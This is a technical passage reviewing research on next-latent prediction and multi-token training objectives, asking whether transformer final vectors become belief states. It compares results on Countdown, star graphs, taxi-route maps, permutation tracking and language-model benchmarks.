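Teoh and colleagues use a single transformer and add a small network, the dynamics model, which predicts the transformer's next final vector from the current one and the next token. They call this next-latent prediction. If $h_t$ is the final vector at position $t$ and $\hat h_{t+1}$ is the dynamics model's prediction of the next one, the loss for one step is

$$-\log p(X_{t+1}\mid h_t) \;+\; \lambda_1\,\ell(\hat h_{t+1}, h_{t+1}) \;+\; \lambda_2\, D\big(p(\cdot\mid h_{t+1})\,\Vert\, p(\cdot\mid\hat h_{t+1})\big).$$

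The first term is the ordinary next-token loss. The second compares the predicted vector with the actual one, using a distance $\ell$ that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The third compares the token probabilities that the output layer computes from the two vectors, again using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second and third terms treat the actual next vector as a fixed target, which makes the network less likely to learn vectors that are easy to predict but uninformative. After training, the transformer works without the dynamics model.

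The theorem behind this method is that $h_t$ is a belief state if the predictions of the next token and the next vector are both perfect. It applies a result that Shalizi and Shalizi use for summaries that have their own update rule. Here the summary is the transformer's final vector, and the update rule is the dynamics model.

Zero-One-Random shows why the update rule matters. An ordinary transformer could use the same final vector after "01" and "10", where the odds for the next token are the same, and attend to the earlier tokens later to tell them apart. The dynamics model can't look back. If a 0 follows "01", that 0 was the random bit, so the next token is certainly 0. If a 0 follows "10", the next token is certainly 1. Given the same vector and the same token, the dynamics model has to make the same prediction for both sequences, so its average loss on that token is at least one bit.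 Training can remove this loss only by giving "01" and "10" different vectors.

The rule also discourages some kinds of unnecessary detail. If attention adds information from an old token to $h_{t+1}$ that was missing from $h_t$, the dynamics model can't predict that part of the vector. The network can avoid this error by carrying the detail from step to step or by leaving it out. The theorem allows both, so it guarantees a belief state but not a minimal one.

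Teoh and colleagues can also apply the dynamics model several times in a row and compare each result with the transformer's actual vector. The theorem requires only one step, but more steps give the network more training signal.

### Predicting several tokens

Multi-token prediction, which trains a network to predict tokens beyond the next one, is now common in large language models. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. The simplest version predicts each future token with a separate output, but this does not guarantee a belief state. DeepSeek's version also gives the network the tokens between the current one and the one being predicted. However, it processes them with extra transformer layers that can attend to all earlier positions, so the current vector doesn't have to contain all the information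 needed for the prediction.

*Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (Ahn, Lamb and Langford, 2025) closes this loophole. To predict the token three steps ahead, its output module receives the final vector at the current position and the two tokens in between, but nothing earlier. Because each prediction is conditioned on any tokens in between, the predictions together give the joint distribution of the future tokens.

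In one of their examples, a sequence begins with four random bits. If the fourth is 1, the next three bits repeat the first three, and if it is 0, they invert the first three. After three bits, each later bit, taken alone, is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a model that predicts each bit with a separate output can ignore the first three bits at this position. But only two of the 16 four-bit continuations can occur, and the first three bits determine which two, so a vector used to predict the continuation jointly has to contain those bits.

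Ahn and colleagues describe the result as a short-horizon belief state. Teoh and colleagues show that predicting the next $k$ tokens jointly is enough for a full belief state if any two histories with the same distribution over those $k$ tokens also have the same distribution over the whole future. Two tokens are enough in Zero-One-Random, but $k$ may have to be very large for a long document.

| Objective | What the network predicts | Does a perfect model's final vector have to be a belief state? |
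|---|---|---|
| Next-token | The next token | No |
| Multi-token, separate outputs | Each of the next few tokens on its own | No |
| Joint multi-token | The next few tokens together | Only if they determine the rest of the future |
| Belief State Transformer | Both ends of every gap | Yes |
| Next-latent | The next token and the next vector | Yes |

### Countdown

Teoh and colleagues compared all five objectives on Countdown, a number puzzle in which the player combines four given numbers to reach a target. For example, 90, 8, 20 and 50 can make 24 through the steps 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. A poor first equation can make the target unreachable, so the network has to look ahead. The team trained the networks on 500,000 puzzles and tested them on targets absent from the training puzzles. The horizon in the table is the number of extra tokens or vectors the network had to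 predict.

| Objective | Horizon 1 | Horizon 4 | Horizon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token, separate outputs | 39.2% | 49.7% | 57.3% |
| Joint multi-token | 39.0% | 49.4% | 55.0% |
| Next-latent | 54.8% | 57.6% | 58.7% |

The ordinary transformer solved 33.1% of the puzzles and the Belief State Transformer solved 42.3%. Neither has a horizon to vary. Next-latent prediction raised the ordinary transformer's accuracy to as much as 58.7%. But predicting eight extra tokens separately, which doesn't guarantee a belief state, reached 57.3%, so most of the improvement evidently doesn't depend on that guarantee.

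The results for a horizon of 1 are more favourable to belief states. Teoh and colleagues also trained networks with only one of the two added loss terms. Networks with only the token-probability term scored 38.2%, and those with only the vector term scored 50.7%. The token-probability term requires only that the current vector give the right joint probabilities for the next two tokens. Joint prediction with a horizon of 1 has the same requirement and scored about the same. The vector term extends the requirement to the entire future and accounts for most of the gain.

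Even so, this term also replaces a single correct token with a target of 768 numbers, a much richer training signal. To separate the two effects, one could let the dynamics model attend to all earlier vectors. The target would be just as rich, but the current vector would no longer have to contain all the information the dynamics model needs.

### Star graphs with less data

On star graphs, next-latent prediction solved nearly 100% of $G(2,10)$, $G(5,5)$ and $G(7,7)$. The Belief State Transformer solved the first two but began to fail on $G(7,7)$. Neither joint nor separate multi-token prediction solved all three, although Ahn and colleagues had solved $G(2,10)$ and $G(5,5)$ with joint prediction.

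The studies used very different amounts of data. Teoh and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 200,000 graphs with labels up to 100. Ahn and colleagues used labels up to 50 and generated 1,024 new graphs for every training step, or about 20 million in 20,000 steps. Teoh and colleagues say that Hu and colleagues also used new graphs for every batch, but Hu and colleagues' appendix describes sets of 8 million examples. Either way, the newer comparison by Teoh and colleagues is much harder. Its results show that next-latent prediction learns from less data, but they don't show that the other methods can't solve these graphs.

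Recurrent networks can help test whether models fail on star graphs because they lack a belief state. Mamba carries a state of fixed size from token to token, so a Mamba model that predicted perfectly would have to contain a belief state. Yet Bachmann and Nagarajan found that Mamba fails on star graphs too, so an architecture that has to carry its state forward is not enough to solve them. When Teoh and colleagues added next-latent prediction to Mamba, it solved many more $G(5,5)$ graphs.

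An objective from outside the belief-state literature also works. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained networks to predict the order in which upcoming tokens appear. On $G(5,5)$ with 30 labels, it was the only tested objective to reach perfect accuracy, and two forms of multi-token prediction failed.

Training a model to predict extra tokens may partly make up for a shortage of data. In Blocksworld, a planning task about rearranging stacks of blocks, *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that predicting two tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 45.6% to 51.3% with the smallest training set, but only from 77.9% to 79.3% with the largest. A more elaborate version of the method, however, reached 85.7% with the largest set.

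### The taxi map under different objectives

Teoh and colleagues also trained 48-layer networks on random taxi walks through Manhattan, with a horizon of 8 for the objectives that have one. Besides the measures that Vafa and colleagues had introduced, they calculated the effective rank of the final vectors, which estimates how many directions the vectors occupy. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of vectors and $p_i$ is each one's share of their sum, the effective rank is

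$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Vectors that vary equally in 50 directions have an effective rank of 50. Weak variation in further directions adds only a little.

| Objective | Valid routes | Compression | Effective rank | Valid routes with random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85.0% |
| Multi-token, separate outputs | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95.0% |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87.0% |
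| Next-latent | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95.0% |

Next-latent prediction did best or tied for best on every measure. Its compression score rose from 0.65 to 0.71, which means the network more often accepted the same continuations after two routes to the same place. Its effective rank was less than a third of the ordinary network's.

The other rows don't fit the theory, though. Predicting tokens separately doesn't guarantee a belief state, yet it gave almost the same effective rank and the same robustness to detours as next-latent prediction. Joint prediction, which has a partial guarantee, had the lowest compression score and the highest effective rank. A low rank can also arise for other reasons. In language models, Teoh found that standard multi-token training cut the effective rank of the output layer from 496 to 131, but that drop doesn't show that the model learned the hidden states of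 English.

Beckmann and colleagues examined two of these networks independently, the one trained on next tokens and the one trained with next-latent prediction:

| Measure | Next-token | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Intersections where edits usually redirect the next move | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| Street connections read by probe | 81.9% | 94.8% |
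| Steps at which a wrong intersection has the strongest signal | 0.56% | 0.24% |
| Long rides without an illegal move | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Detour success | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Compression | 0.523 | 0.556 |

Ordinary training had already produced an almost perfect representation of the taxi's location, so next-latent prediction could improve it only slightly. The clearest improvement was in the street connections, which specify where each possible move leads. Beckmann and colleagues point out that this fits the objective, because the dynamics model has to predict the next state from the current state and a move. The network also confused intersections less than half as often, but it recovered from its mistakes in 77.4% of cases, down from 91.2%.

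The insertion test, which inserts an intersection's signal and then a move, gave the opposite result for streets. The correct neighbour was among the five signals that grew most for 39.7% of streets in the ordinary network, but only 17.5% in the next-latent network. Beckmann and colleagues trust the probe more because the insertion test supplies only one earlier location, while the networks normally use several. The evidence that next-latent prediction improves the map therefore comes mostly from the probe.

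Detour success rose by one percentage point, compared with ten in the original study. The gap is partly due to differences in the tests. Teoh and colleagues substituted random legal turns on routes of limited length, while Beckmann and colleagues forced the least likely legal turn and included longer routes. There was only one network per objective, so the one-point difference could also be chance. The map measurements don't directly test the theorem's prediction, because they come from the layers where each score was highest and the theorem concerns only the final vector.

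### Running the update rule on its own

If final vectors follow an update rule, the dynamics model should continue a sequence without the transformer. Teoh and colleagues tested this on even permutations of five objects, where the network must give the current arrangement after every token. They trained two-layer transformers on 12-token sequences and tested them on 36-token sequences. Neither the ordinary transformer nor the one with next-latent prediction could track the arrangement much beyond the training length. An ordinary transformer trained on 36-token sequences also failed, as expected for such a shallow network.

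The researchers had the transformer compute the vector for the first token and the dynamics model update it one token at a time. The dynamics model was more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36 tokens, although it had trained only on single steps and had fewer than half as many parameters as the transformer. For this run, they left out the token-probability term, so the dynamics model learned the rule entirely from predicting vectors.

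This is the best evidence that next-latent prediction creates a state with a usable update rule, but it doesn't show that ordinary training fails to create one. On this task, an accurate transformer has to represent the arrangement in its final vector anyway, because it has to output the arrangement. So a dynamics model fitted afterwards to an ordinary transformer's vectors might learn the same rule, at least from sequences short enough for the transformer to handle.

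### Stories and larger language models

Even when the true belief state is unknown, researchers can measure how well a final vector predicts later tokens. Teoh and colleagues trained networks on TinyStories, a collection of simple artificial stories. They then froze each network and fitted 20 linear probes to its final vectors, each predicting the token at a different distance, from one to 20 tokens ahead.

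Next-latent prediction matched ordinary training at predicting the next token and did better at predicting distant ones, even with a horizon of 1. The Belief State Transformer and both forms of multi-token prediction did worse than ordinary training at predicting the next token, and the two multi-token methods lost accuracy quickly at greater distances. So the final vector can hold more accessible information about later text than ordinary training puts there, without making next-token predictions worse. Ordinary training may still store some of that extra information in the vector in a form that a linear probe can't read, or at earlier positions that attention can access.

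The advantage was much smaller in larger models. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and tested them on standard multiple-choice and word-prediction benchmarks. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower values are better.

| Objective | Horizon | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | – | 10.52 | 58.82% |
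| Multi-token, separate outputs | 2 | 11.00 | 58.69% |
| Joint multi-token | 2 | 11.18 | 58.63% |
| Next-latent | 1 | 10.83 | 58.79% |
| Next-latent | 2 | 10.88 | 59.21% |

With a horizon of 2, next-latent prediction improved average accuracy by 0.39 percentage points but also increased the next-token loss by about 0.03 nats. A horizon of 1 is enough for the theorem, but it gave slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training. Teoh and colleagues call the gains modest and inconsistent across tasks.

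The larger benefit was speed. In speculative decoding, a faster model drafts several tokens and the full model checks them all at once, keeping those that agree with its own predictions. The dynamics model can draft as many tokens as needed by updating the vector repeatedly. The model with a horizon of 2 generated text up to 3.3 times as fast as token-by-token generation, and on books it accepted an average of 4.86 drafted tokens at a time. On code, it was 2.4 times as fast.

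These drafts also provide some evidence about the belief state. The dynamics model has no access to earlier positions, so the current vector must contain enough information to predict several tokens of ordinary prose. Several tokens is still far short of the rest of a document, and there is no comparison with a dynamics model fitted to an ordinary transformer.

At 1.3 billion parameters, predicting the next vector didn't slow training with a horizon of 1, but each step took about 11% longer with a horizon of 2 and 79% longer with a horizon of 8. The best Countdown result therefore used considerably more computation than ordinary training for the same number of steps. The Belief State Transformer was slower still, running at less than a third of the normal speed even when it used only 10% of the pairs of beginnings and endings. Teoh and colleagues left it out of their language and taxi comparisons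 because of the computation it required.

Hu and colleagues had already made the Belief State Transformer more practical by sharing weights between the encoders, sampling 2% of the pairs, and giving ordinary next-token prediction 90% of the weight in the loss. On TinyStories, these changes lowered its next-token loss from 1.013 to 0.926, about the same as an ordinary transformer's 0.929. But its previous-token loss rose from 1.110 to 1.268, and the proof that the forward vector is a belief state relies on previous-token prediction.

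Next-latent prediction also meets the conditions of its theorem less closely in large models. The error in predicting the next vector rose near the end of training with both optimisers Teoh and colleagues tried. The drafts kept improving, so they suspect that the scale or arrangement of the vectors changed without harming the token predictions, but they could not find the cause.

An independent group has since used next-latent prediction for BabyLM, a competition for language models trained on small amounts of text. In experiments with 10 million words, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* found that the objective improved the fit to measurements of human reading and raised accuracy on five of seven tasks after fine-tuning. A change to the attention mechanism had a larger effect on grammar than the objective did.

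Gains of this size don't require a belief state. Standard multi-token training trains the extra outputs on the token that actually occurred, and much of that signal is noise because several tokens could have followed. Teoh removes the noise by training these outputs towards the probabilities the model computes once it reaches the later position. The extra layers can attend to all earlier positions, so the final vector doesn't have to summarise the past. At 1.2 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy from 56.75% with ordinary training to 57.31%, while standard multi-token prediction reached only 56.80%. The tests and training data differ from those of the next-latent experiment, but the 0.56-point gain is at least as large as the one from forcing a belief state.
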